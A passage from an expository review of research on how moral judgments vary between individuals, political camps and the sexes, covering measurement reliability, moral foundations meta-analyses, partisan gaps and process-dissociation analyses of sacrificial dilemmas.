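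Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as judgments about moral foundations items and items from a questionnaire on cooperation. He had hypothesized that dilemma judgments would be less stable, as one might expect given that dilemmas are deliberately hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise point out that an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.66. The agreement between the studies is less informative than it looks, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, which should be more reliable than a rating of one dilemma, though their yes/no answers also carried less information than a seven-point rating.

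A correlation of 0.66 means that about a third of the variance in answers to a typical dilemma did not last a week. Removing this error would make the average distance between two members of the same group about 19% smaller, but it would increase an observed gap between groups of d = 0.5 only to 0.62.

The correlation can also be low when relatively few people change their ratings. In Transplant, a surgeon could kill one patient to give his organs to five others. Only 30% of participants changed their rating, the fewest for any of the dilemmas, yet the correlation was just 0.61. Presumably most people gave nearly the same answer, so even a few changes made up a large part of the small spread. A question's reliability therefore depends on the population. A question that divides a country may be reliable there but unreliable within a religious community whose members nearly all agree.

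Everyday conflicts might produce steadier judgments than stories about sharks and poison gas. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of 2,159 participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating on two disputes, then did so again after a short task. In the control group, which learned nothing about other people's opinions, the verdict changed or confidence fell in 5.3% of judgments. The figure was 15.9% among participants who saw how many Reddit users disagreed with them.

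The 5.3% is probably a low estimate of error, since people made the second judgment minutes after the first and could easily remember their answer. The experiment was also designed to study change, and it reveals little about lasting differences between people. With only two disputes per person, we can't tell whether a participant who blamed the poster twice is generally severe or happened to get two stories that upset them. The choice of disputes also exaggerates disagreement. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many divided cases, so in 105 of the 135 disputes, at least 30% of Reddit users had sided with the minority.

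### Strict people and people who give high numbers

Retesting does not remove differences in how people use the answer scale. Someone who habitually marks 10 where others mark 7 will probably do so again next week, and the statistical model will count the habit as a stable personal difference. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore treats differences between participants' average ratings as ambiguous and counts only their reactions to particular voices or faces as personal taste. Doing the same with moral judgments would discard too much, since some people really are stricter than others.

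Research on punitive damages shows how much the answer scale can matter. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service about personal injury cases. The respondents largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. Dollar amounts have no upper limit, so two equally outraged people can pick very different sums.

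Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade also report, in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, that ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 were much the same across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Individuals may agree less than some summaries suggest. Sunstein notes in *The outrage heuristic* that the judgments of one group of six or twelve people predict those of other such groups. Averages of twelve people's ratings vary about 3.5 times less than individual ratings, so groups can agree closely even when their members do not.

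Some differences in people's ratings reflect how much control they feel over their lives, rather than moral principles or meaningless response habits. In *Sense of Personal Control Intensifies Moral Judgments of Others' Actions*, people who felt more in control gave more intense judgments across a range of scenarios. Researchers can reduce the influence of response habits by measuring them separately. *What is the moral person like?* does this for ratings of people's moral character, in two samples totaling 458 participants. A general tendency to rate people positively strongly influenced the ratings, but impressions of moral character were still largely idiosyncratic.

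The correction for reliability cannot help if groups use the scale differently, because this kind of error shifts the group averages instead of just widening the spread. For example, if older people were more likely to choose the end of a scale, they would seem stricter than younger people even if both condemned the same acts equally.

### Personal differences that remain

Judgments about who deserves moral concern vary with the person judging as well as with who or what is being judged. In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) measured both influences in two studies with 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some entities, such as particular animals, received more concern than others, and some people showed more concern overall. The interaction between person and entity explained as much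 variance as either did alone. For example, one person might care more about pigs than about chimpanzees, and another the reverse. Comparing two groups' overall levels of concern would miss this interaction.

Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes online tools for reasoning, reports that a person's past answers help to predict new ones, which they would not do if such personal patterns were only noise. It fitted a separate statistical model to each person's moral judgments, using 15 features of the scenarios, and then predicted that person's judgments of scenarios left out of the model. For most people about eight features were enough, but which eight differed from person to person. It also emphasizes that answers to most scenarios covered the whole scale. That is weaker evidence, because in a large sample one careless answer at each end is enough to cover it.

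Even a reliable estimate of how much people differ does not show how they differ. Two people may both value loyalty but give it different weight, or one may admire loyalty that the other condemns. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared these possibilities using judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes from about 20,000 people. People judging faces mostly gave different weights to the same qualities. For artworks, 28% of raters had the opposite preference to the population's between figurative and abstract work, though far fewer did when another sample judged the same pictures. Whether moral judgments are more like judgments of faces or of art has yet to be tested, but the method could be applied to them because it needed only 10 to 20 judgments per person.

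The largest of these studies to compare individuals with groups concerns offensive language. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions, with at least 450 from each region. Each participant rated 35 English-language social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Davani and colleagues regard calling a comment offensive as a moral judgment because it separates right from wrong ways of speaking.

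They then fitted a model with terms for regions, countries, individuals and comments. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Yet 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly, and the regional differences persisted when the model adjusted for age, sex or socioeconomic status. With about 150,000 ratings, even small differences were detectable.

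The other 56.9% combines differences in how offensive the comments are, some people's strong reactions to particular comments, and error. The published shares do not separate these. Because participants rated each comment only once, the strong reactions cannot be told apart from error. Half the comments came from a pool in which earlier raters had tended to disagree, which probably reduced the differences between comments and so raised the percentage due to individuals.

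The 39.5% also includes differences in how people use the rating scale. Participants who scored one point above their country's average for care on the MFQ-2 rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the corresponding figure for purity was 0.05. Moral concerns may shape what people find offensive, or some people may tend to choose high numbers on both measures. Either way, the effects are too small to explain most of the variation between individuals.

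Country and region together make up 3.6% of all the variance. They make up about 8% of what remains after removing the 56.9% that comes from error and reactions to single comments. This remainder reflects stable tendencies of people and places. Differences between individuals within the same country make up the other 92% of it, about eleven times as much. Even if half of that 92% came from how people use the scale, the rest would still be more than five times as large as the share for country and region.

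## Party and political ideology

Some of the variation in moral judgment within a country follows political lines, and psychologists have argued for nearly two decades about how much. Researchers usually ask people either which party they support or where they stand on a scale, typically of seven points, from liberal to conservative. The two answers don't coincide, since each American party contains moderates, and many self-described liberals and conservatives belong to neither party.

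### Different foundations for different camps

In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) proposed that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations, which also include loyalty, authority and purity. They call care and fairness individualizing because they protect individuals, and the other three binding because they hold groups together.

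They tested the idea in four studies. In the first, 1,613 visitors to Project Implicit, a research website, rated how relevant each kind of concern was to their moral thinking. In the second, 2,212 American visitors rated relevance and also said how much they agreed with moral statements. In the third, 8,193 volunteers on YourMorals.org, a site that Haidt and his colleagues use for research, said how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. The options ran from nothing to a million dollars, plus "never for any amount of money".

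The table gives the effect of political identity in the second and third studies. A value of 0.39 means that a person one standard deviation more conservative scores 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. Negative values mean that liberals score higher.

| Foundation | Relevance to moral thinking | Agreement with moral statements | Money required to violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
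| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The very large effects in the middle column estimate how strong the relationship would be without measurement error. The loyalty statements had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.24, so people who agreed with one were barely more likely to agree with the others. Multiplying the loyalty effect of 0.67 by the square root of 0.24 gives about 0.33, roughly what a researcher would find with the actual scores. For authority, where alpha was 0.64, the same calculation lowers the effect only from 0.62 to 0.50.

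The money study did not support the claim about care and fairness. After Graham and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and religious attendance, conservatives demanded slightly more money than liberals to violate either one. They suggested that conservatives are more reluctant to trade any moral rule for money, and so asked for more on all five foundations. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The effect on purity may have been so small because this study, unlike the first two, adjusted for religious attendance. Conservatives attend services more often, so some of the apparent political difference over purity may be religious.

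The same study included 1,034 libertarians, who on every foundation were less likely than either liberals or conservatives to refuse such acts outright. Graham and colleagues suggest that libertarians may support the Republican Party for economic reasons while resembling liberals in their moral profile. A party's average would not show how a minority like this differs from other supporters.

For the fourth study, the researchers counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. Contrary to the prediction, the Unitarians used words connected with loyalty, such as "group" and "nation", more often than the Baptists. Raters who read the passages without knowing their source found that the Unitarians often used these words to reject group loyalty. Once the researchers accounted for context, the denominations differed as predicted on all five foundations, from d = 0.41 for loyalty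 to d = 1.82 for care. But the researchers had picked these denominations because other scholars regarded them as the most liberal and the most conservative of the major churches, and preachers may differ more than their congregations do.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the differences "were neither binary nor absolute". People at every point on the political scale considered care and fairness highly relevant. In the first study, the average effect of political identity was 0.25, compared with 0.09 for gender and less for age, income and education. Ideology was the best of these predictors of people's moral concerns, but it explained only about 6% of the variance (0.25 squared).

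### The size of the correlations

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combined 605 effect sizes from 89 samples, covering 33,804 people in independent samples and another 192,870 from YourMorals.org. The results supported the basic pattern but varied more between samples than earlier work had suggested.

Most of the samples of known origin in that meta-analysis came from the United States, so Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, combined data on 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. He describes his correlations, shown in the table, as quite similar in size to those of Kivikangas and colleagues.

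| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Between-group share | d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% | 0.31 | 88% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | 0.50 | 80% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 0.59 | 77% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 0.84 | 67% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% | 0.78 | 70% |

The between-group share is the square of the correlation, r. Calculating an overlap requires two groups rather than a scale, so the table uses d = 2r/√(1 − r²), the gap between two equally large groups that would produce the same share. If moral scores change steadily along the political scale, d is also the gap between people one standard deviation left of the average and people one standard deviation right of it.

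Even for authority, 85% of the variance is among people with the same political position, and for care the figure is 98%. Some of this is measurement error, but most of the variance would still be among people with the same position if that error were removed. With a reliability of 0.6, for example, the share of variance in authority associated with political position would rise from 15% to 25%.

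These are averages over very different populations. We can use the variance that Castilla-Estévez reports between samples to calculate a range that should include about 95% of comparable populations. For authority, the correlation ranges from roughly 0.08 (an overlap of 94%) to 0.63 (an overlap of 42%). For care, it ranges from −0.41 to 0.12, so in some populations conservatives may value care slightly more than liberals do.

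### Who answers the questionnaire

Part of the variation comes from how researchers recruited people. Young (2021) reports in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*, a digest of the first meta-analysis, that effects were about twice as large in the YourMorals.org data as in independent samples. Doubling a correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the between-group share from 4% to 16% and lowers the overlap from 84% to 66%. Relying on the website's data alone would therefore overstate the share that politics explains by a factor of about four.

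Castilla-Estévez also found larger correlations on the website. After he adjusted for other features of the samples, the correlations were about 0.12 higher for loyalty, 0.14 for purity and 0.17 for authority. The website made no significant difference for fairness. Its questionnaire was in English, so he suspects that its respondents in countries such as Latvia or Morocco had unusually close ties to the English-speaking world.

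People who choose to fill in a moral survey probably have more extreme politics than average, and having more people at the ends of the scale raises the correlation, but not enough to double it. For this alone to raise a correlation from 0.2 to 0.4, the standard deviation of ideology would have to more than double, which a seven-point scale hardly allows, so the visitors' morals must also fit their politics more closely.

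Kivikangas and colleagues found some support for this, since part of the inflation was related to political interest. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas explains that liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics resembled each other more. Among Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all on the moral foundations. Young likewise reports that in representative samples of Black Americans, conservatism was only very weakly associated with authority and purity.

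The claim that conservatives care less about harm seems to describe conservative men somewhat better than conservative women. According to Young, conservative women were about as concerned with care as liberal women, so the association between conservatism and lower concern came from men. In Castilla-Estévez's data, the links between ideology and both care and fairness were also weaker in samples with more women.

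Political gaps in moral judgment also vary by country. Kivikangas and colleagues found larger gaps in the United States and New Zealand than in Europe. Castilla-Estévez reports that the gaps over fairness, authority and purity depended partly on national culture and were generally wider where people held more individualistic values. None of the cultural measures made a significant difference to the gaps over care and loyalty.

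The two meta-analyses reached different results on whether the labels of political scales matter. In Kivikangas and colleagues' data, left-right scales showed larger differences over care and fairness, while liberal-conservative scales showed larger differences over the binding foundations. Castilla-Estévez found no significant effect of the labels and suggests that cultural differences between countries may explain the earlier result.

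### Why the ends of the scale look further apart

Many well-known comparisons of liberals with conservatives leave out everyone in between, and others include only "strong" liberals and "strong" conservatives. Both kinds give a larger d than comparing everyone on the left with everyone on the right, even if the data are otherwise the same.

The correlation between conservatism and authority scores is 0.39. If political positions follow a bell curve and we split the population at the median, the average positions of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart on ideology. Multiplying by 0.39 gives a gap of 0.62 standard deviations in authority scores. The standard deviation within each half is 0.95 times that of the whole population, so d is 0.65 and the two halves' authority scores overlap by 74%.

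If the comparison includes only people two standard deviations to the left and people two standard deviations to the right, the two groups are 4 standard deviations apart on ideology, and their average authority scores differ by about 1.55. Dividing by a within-group standard deviation of 0.92 gives d = 1.69, which corresponds to an overlap of 40%. The correlation is 0.39 in both comparisons, but this one leaves out almost the entire population.

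Moral judgments usually differ less between two parties' voters than between people on the two halves of the ideology scale, because some conservatives vote for the left-wing party and some liberals for the right-wing one. But party can predict judgments better than ideology on issues where the parties take opposing positions.

*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) reports averages of actual scores for the 2,212 Americans in the second of its four studies. On the authority statements, scored from 0 to 5, liberals averaged 2.39 and conservatives 3.58. With the two groups weighted equally, the within-group standard deviation is 0.87, so d is about 1.4 and the overlap about 50%. The difference is larger between people at the liberal and conservative endpoints of the political scale, who averaged 2.05 and 3.93, which makes d about 2.2 and the overlap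 28%.

The choice of questions mattered just as much. When the same volunteers rated how relevant authority was to their moral thinking, the gap between all liberals and all conservatives was only d = 0.55. Their ratings of loyalty's relevance differed by just 0.12 points between all liberals and all conservatives, and by 0.06 between the extremes.

Liberals and conservatives overlapped by only 37% on purity in Hanel and colleagues' data, which contained no moderates. The same overlap was 70% in Castilla-Estévez's meta-analysis. The two samples differ in other ways, but excluding moderates must explain part of the gap.

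### Verdicts on contested issues

Parties differ most on questions about particular practices. On abortion, Gallup's poll found 73% among Democrats against about 18% among Republicans, a gap that means about 30% of the variation in answers lies between the parties. That share is twice the figure for authority in the meta-analysis and more than ten times the figure for care.

Some of that difference also comes from leaving out independents, whose answers are close to the national average. If independents made up 40% of the population and each party 30%, differences between the three groups would account for only 18% of the variance.

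About a fifth of Republicans and 27% of Democrats disagree with their party's majority on abortion. On the death penalty, about 16% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats do, according to a Pew Research Center survey that counts people who lean toward a party along with its members.

The comparison is easier to understand as the chance that two people disagree. The table counts every answer as for or against, so people who did not call abortion acceptable are counted as against it, and people who did not favor the death penalty are counted as against that.

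| Question | Two Democrats disagree | Two Republicans disagree | A Democrat and a Republican disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion morally acceptable? | 39% | 30% | 65% |
| Do you favor the death penalty? | 50% | 27% | 49% |

A Democrat is much more likely to disagree about abortion with a Republican than with another Democrat. The parties are 33 points apart on the death penalty, but Democrats are so divided on it that a Democrat is as likely to disagree with another Democrat as with a Republican.

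Pollsters ask about abortion and gender change because people argue about them. A pollster who asked about theft or cruelty to children would presumably find much less disagreement, so a list of contested issues shows the largest differences between the parties.

Abstract foundations also predict these verdicts imperfectly, since the same principle can support opposite conclusions. Two people who both rate care highest might disagree about the death penalty, one opposing it because killing is cruel and the other favoring it out of concern for the victims. Parties, by contrast, take public positions on abortion, and people can adopt their party's position without sharing the moral reasoning behind it.

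### Sorting and its effect on the gap

The gap between parties can grow substantially when people change party for moral reasons. Suppose two parties have 100 members each, and 60 members of the first and 40 of the second accept abortion. If half of the members who disagree with their own party's majority switch sides, 20 opponents of abortion leave the first party and 20 supporters leave the second. Now 80% of the first party and 20% of the second accept abortion, so the gap has grown from 20 to 60 percentage points.

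The gap has tripled from 20 points to 60, and the between-group share of the variation has risen from 4% to 36%, because party membership now matches people's views on abortion more closely. No one has changed their view, so 100 of the 200 people still accept abortion.

The gap in Gallup's poll cannot show how far apart the parties would be if people had joined them at random. Surveys that draw a new sample each time, such as the General Social Survey in the United States, can show that the gap between parties is widening. They cannot by themselves show how much of the change comes from people switching parties and how much from parties persuading their members.

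Self-described ideology has the same problem. People may call themselves conservative partly because they value tradition and authority. A correlation between conservatism and valuing authority would then partly restate what they mean by the word. Graham and colleagues reduced this risk by avoiding overtly partisan topics in the relevance items. The moral statements were less neutral. One was that chastity is "still an important virtue for teenagers today", and others concerned government policy. This may be one reason the gap over authority and purity was larger for the statements than for the relevance ratings.

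Graham and colleagues also measured political identity indirectly, by testing how quickly people associate themselves with liberal or conservative politicians. This test produced the same pattern of moral differences, so the gap does not depend on how people interpret a single question about ideology. But someone might make those associations quickly because of their moral views, so the test does not remove the circularity.

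### Which comes first

If moral intuitions shape people's politics, a change in someone's moral foundations should come before a change in their political attitudes. Panel studies can test this because they collect data from the same people more than once.

The results so far do not favor moral foundations theory. In a panel study published in 2017, Smith, Alford and colleagues found that people's foundation scores varied considerably over time, but found little evidence that these changes accounted for changes in political attitudes. They also found little evidence that the foundations are heritable. The 2019 work by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith went further, finding that ideology changed before foundation scores did.

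In 2014, Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the 2017 study for another journal. He objected that the measurements in the first wave, which came from a study of twins, had problems that no later analysis could fix.

Measurement error is a serious problem for a study of change. Suppose 30% of the variance in a foundation score is error, which is close to the better retest results for the questionnaire, and people's real positions in the two waves have a correlation of 0.95. Only about a tenth of the variance in the measured changes would then come from real change. Even if real changes strongly influenced politics, the measured changes would seem to have little effect.

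This weakens the case against the theory more than it supports the theory. Poor measurement could explain why changes in moral foundations failed to predict changes in politics. It less easily explains why ideology predicted later moral attitudes in Hatemi and colleagues' data, although measuring ideology more accurately than moral attitudes can produce such a one-sided result. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that the gap between liberals and conservatives must come from moral differences that preceded their politics, but it does not show how much of the gap politics has created.

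The same person's moral judgments could both influence their choice of party and be influenced by it. For example, someone might become a Republican over abortion and later adopt the party's view of the death penalty. A panel study that averages over issues and people could find only a weak effect in each direction, even if each effect is strong for some people on some issues.

### Imagined differences between the sides

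People tend to think that liberals and conservatives are further apart morally than they are. Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked 2,212 Americans to complete halves of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Each person received four of the six combinations of questionnaire half and point of view.

Participants correctly identified the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives on every foundation. But Graham and colleagues report in a manuscript of the study that the typical liberal and typical conservative participants imagined differed by an average of 1.41 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the actual averages differed by 0.57. Even people at the two ends of the ideology scale differed by only 0.98 points.

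The comparison with the extremes matters because "typical" is ambiguous. Some participants may have pictured a conservative who holds every view associated with conservatism, rather than an average one. That could explain why their answers exceeded the group average, but not why they also exceeded the answers of people who called themselves strongly conservative. The volunteers were not representative of the country, so Graham and colleagues also compared the guesses with a national telephone survey of 1,001 people and again found exaggeration.

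Liberals made the largest errors, underestimating how relevant conservatives find care by 1.5 standard deviations. Moderates underestimated it by 0.79 standard deviations, and conservatives themselves by 0.44. Liberals and conservatives overestimated conservative agreement with the authority statements by nearly the same amount, 0.67 and 0.64. Hostility toward the other side cannot be the whole explanation, since people also exaggerated how extreme their own side was.

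Asking people for a group's typical answer measures what they think its average is, but not how much they think its members vary. Tartaglione and de-Wit came closer to measuring that by asking about shared opinions. Their American participants guessed that Republicans and Democrats overlapped by 43%, when the actual figure was 71%. Participants could have made most of this error by exaggerating the gap between the party averages, even if they judged the variation within each party correctly. Doubling a gap of d = 0.75 without changing the spread would lower the overlap from 71% to 45%.

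## Sex

The modern debate about whether women and men judge right and wrong differently began with two American psychologists, Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan. Kohlberg described moral dilemmas to people and asked what the person in each one should do and why. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts and placed each person at one of six stages of moral development. Concern for close relationships and other people's approval belonged to the third stage, while universal principles of justice belonged to the highest.

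Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scale treated one kind of moral thinking as a step toward another. As EBSCO's *Gender and Morality* describes her view, women often approach moral questions through an "ethics of care", which emphasizes relationships and responsibilities, while men are more inclined toward justice. Critics also pointed out that Kohlberg had developed his theory mainly from studies of males.

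If Gilligan was right about the scale, women should score lower on it than men, but studies that used Kohlberg's measure found few such differences. Women and men might still reach the same stage by different kinds of reasoning. *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) combined studies that had compared women's and men's use of care and justice reasoning. Women used care reasoning more (d = 0.28), and men used justice reasoning more (d = 0.19). These gaps correspond to overlaps of 89% and 92%. A randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the sexes did not differ.

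The gaps also varied from study to study. The features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16% of this variation for care reasoning and 17% for justice reasoning. Some of the rest is sampling error, but the dilemma also affects which kind of reasoning people use. Almost anyone is likely to use care reasoning when discussing a friend in trouble, so women may use more of it partly because they discuss different dilemmas.

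*Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, covers how well people notice that a situation raises a moral issue, a step that comes before judging it. Women scored higher by 0.25 on average, a gap about as large as the one in care reasoning.

### Moral foundations in 67 countries

The largest comparison of women's and men's moral concerns is *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020). It analyzed answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 336,691 people, and then from a separate sample of 11,969 people in 19 countries. In both samples, women scored higher than men on care, fairness and purity. The differences in loyalty and authority were negligible on average but varied greatly between countries, so an average near zero may combine countries where men score higher with countries where women do.

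*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) lists the sizes of the gaps between women and men. Positive values in the table mean that women scored higher.

| Foundation | Gap in the first sample | Overlap | Gap in the second sample | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.45 | 82% | 0.27 | 89% |
| Fairness | 0.17 | 93% | 0.15 | 94% |
| Loyalty | 0.03 | 99% | −0.05 | 98% |
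| Authority | 0.00 | 100% | −0.03 | 99% |
| Purity | 0.20 | 92% | 0.11 | 96% |

Zakharin and Bates do not name the unit of these differences, but they are probably standardized. If they were points on the questionnaire's scale, the standardized gaps would be only slightly larger, since the standard deviation is usually a little under one point.

The care gap in the first sample is probably larger than the gap in the general population. The data came from YourMorals.org, the volunteer website where political gaps were about twice as large as in independent samples, and about three quarters of the respondents were American. Zakharin and Bates also list care gaps of 0.25 in New Zealand, 0.21 in Sweden and 0.20 in a mostly Western international sample. These are close to the 0.27 in Atari and colleagues' second sample, so a typical care gap on this questionnaire is between 0.2 and 0.3.

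People's answers about care vary from one test to the next, which makes the measured gap between women and men smaller than the true gap. With retest correlations of 0.51 to 0.71, a measured gap of 0.27 standard deviations implies a true gap of 0.32 to 0.38. Women's and men's stable levels of concern would still overlap by about 85% or more.

The newer MFQ-2 changes the pattern for fairness and purity. Zakharin and Bates gave it to 830 people in the United States and 1,659 in the United Kingdom. Women scored higher on equality, by about 0.32 standard deviations in the United States and 0.18 in the United Kingdom. Men scored higher on proportionality, the view that rewards should match contributions, by about 0.28 and 0.20. The original fairness score mixes the two ideas, so these opposite differences partly cancel out and make women and men look more alike on fairness than they are.

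The purity gap disappeared in both countries. Zakharin and Bates suggest that it had come from statements about disgust in the old questionnaire, since women are on average more easily disgusted. If so, women had not been more concerned with moral purity than men.

Results for care on the MFQ-2 conflict. Zakharin and Bates's figures imply a gap between men and women of about a third of a standard deviation in each country, but the researchers who introduced the questionnaire found a gap of only 0.03 among 3,902 people from 19 populations. The size of the gap varies by country, which may explain some of the conflict.

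### Larger gaps in more equal countries

Atari and colleagues found that sex differences were larger in individualist, Western and gender-equal societies. Social role theory, which attributes such differences to unequal roles, seems to predict the opposite. It holds that people learn what women and men are like by observing what each sex does. Where women do most of the caregiving, children learn to expect women to be caring, and girls learn to meet that expectation. As women and men take on more similar work, their moral concerns should become more alike.

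An alternative explanation is that equality lets men and women act on inherent differences in their values. In *Cross-National Variation in the Size of Sex Differences in Values*, Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz (2009) drew on evolutionary and role theories to suggest that women inherently value benevolence more than men do, and that people in equal societies are freer to pursue the values they inherently care about. The same freedom might widen the gap in concern for others' suffering.

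The pattern could also come partly from the questionnaire. Random error shrinks a standardized difference, so the gap will look smaller in countries where the questionnaire is less reliable. A true gap of 0.40 would appear as 0.33 where reliability is 0.7 and as 0.25 where it is 0.4. People may also judge themselves against others of their own sex. A woman in a strictly segregated society might rate herself as average in caring compared with other women, which would hide a difference from men.

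Gender-equal countries also tend to be rich, which makes the effect of equality hard to isolate. Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, reviewed 54 articles and reanalyzed 27 meta-analyses and large studies of psychological sex differences. Economic measures such as gross domestic product best predicted the size of the differences. Differences in personality and negative emotions were larger in countries with better living conditions, while those in sexual behavior, partner preferences and mathematics were smaller. Balducci (2023), in *Linking gender differences with gender equality*, likewise found larger differences in personality and basic values in gender-equal countries, but no link between equality and the gap in mathematics scores.

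The results for partner preferences fit poorly with the idea that freedom simply reveals inherited differences. Women's and men's preferences are more alike in better living conditions, even though evolutionary psychologists have long regarded mate choice as one of the clearest cases of inherited difference. A defender of the idea could reply that poverty creates additional differences in what people need from a partner. That may be true, but then each trait needs its own explanation.

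Comparisons of particular countries are less decisive. Arutyunova and colleagues found that men were more willing than women to harm one person to save five, by d = 0.24 in Russia and d = 0.49 in a Western sample. The Western gap was wider because Western men accepted these sacrifices more than Russian men did, while women in the two samples did not differ. But the difference between the two gaps is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

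Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020), in *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, gave the original questionnaire to 150 women and 150 men in Pakistan. Women scored higher on care (p = 0.001), which at this sample size implies a d of just under 0.4. That is larger than the typical gap in the mostly Western samples, even though Pakistan ranks low on gender equality. The sample was small and came mostly from universities, so this exception does not refute the broader pattern.

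The international data count against the simple prediction that moral differences between the sexes fade as countries become more equal. They do not show that the remaining differences are innate, since rich and individualist societies may also encourage people to express identities they have learned. Herlitz and colleagues therefore decline to draw causal conclusions from their results. A better test would follow the same countries over decades as their laws and economies change, provided the questionnaire stayed equally reliable.

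### Refusing to harm and caring about outcomes

In sacrificial dilemmas, women are less willing than men to harm one person to save several, but this difference alone does not show whether women are more averse to causing harm or less concerned with outcomes.

*Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalyzed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. It separated these tendencies using process dissociation, a method that compares people's answers to two versions of each dilemma, only one of which has the harm producing the better outcome. Participants answered 20 questions on subjects including murder, torture and lying, according to PsyPost's *Gender difference in moral judgments rooted in emotion, not reasoning, study finds*.

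Suppose villagers are hiding from soldiers and a baby starts to cry. In the first version, the soldiers will kill everyone, including the baby, unless someone smothers it. Concern for outcomes favors smothering the baby, and aversion to causing harm opposes it. In the second version, the soldiers will only put the villagers to forced labor. Killing the baby would then do more harm than it prevents, so both tendencies favor refusing.

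Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer. If it does not, let D be the probability that aversion to causing harm does. If neither tendency decides the answer, the method assumes that the person accepts the harm. It then works in three steps:

- When the harm produces the worse outcome, the person refuses if either tendency decides the answer. The probability of refusing is U + (1 − U)D.
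- When the harm produces the better outcome, the person refuses only if concern for outcomes does not decide the answer and aversion to harm does. The probability is (1 − U)D.
- Subtracting the second probability from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

The table applies these formulas to two invented people who each judge ten pairs.

| | Refusals when harm gives the worse outcome | Refusals when harm gives the better outcome | Concern for outcomes (U) | Aversion to causing harm (D) |
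|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Man | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The man and the woman respond equally to the change in outcomes, but the man is more willing to cause harm, including when it does no good. A researcher who used only the ordinary dilemmas would see that he accepts six sacrifices and she accepts four, and might wrongly conclude that he cares more about saving lives.

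Friesdorf and colleagues' results resembled this example. On the ordinary dilemmas, men were more willing than women to make the sacrifice (d = 0.52). Women were more averse to causing harm (d = 0.57), while men were only slightly more concerned with outcomes (d = 0.10). Men's and women's scores overlap by 78% on aversion to harm and by 96% on concern for outcomes.

Friesdorf and colleagues attribute the difference to women's stronger emotional reactions to harm rather than to how the sexes evaluate outcomes. Friesdorf also said the result contradicts the stereotype that women are less rational because they are more emotional. The small gap in concern for outcomes supports her, but process dissociation does not measure emotion. Researchers only infer from a pattern of refusals that something makes people avoid harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes four American studies that offer some indirect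 support. In these studies, people with more empathic concern were more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

In these dilemmas, refusing to cause harm means doing nothing, so a general reluctance to intervene would also look like aversion to harm. A later method, the CNI model, adds cases in which a moral norm requires people to act, such as by preventing someone else from causing harm. Women were still more sensitive to norms than men (pooled correlation 0.50), and they also had a stronger general preference for inaction (0.27). A reluctance to intervene may therefore explain some of the gap that Friesdorf and colleagues found, but not all of it. An aversion to causing harm also cannot easily explain why women were more responsive to norms that call for action.

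The correlation of 0.50 would mean an overlap of only about 56%, far lower than for any other sex difference described here. The correlation comes from just four samples, two American, one Chinese and one Japanese, and its confidence interval spans overlaps from about 25% to 91%. In the Japanese sample, the preference for inaction also did not differ significantly between the sexes.

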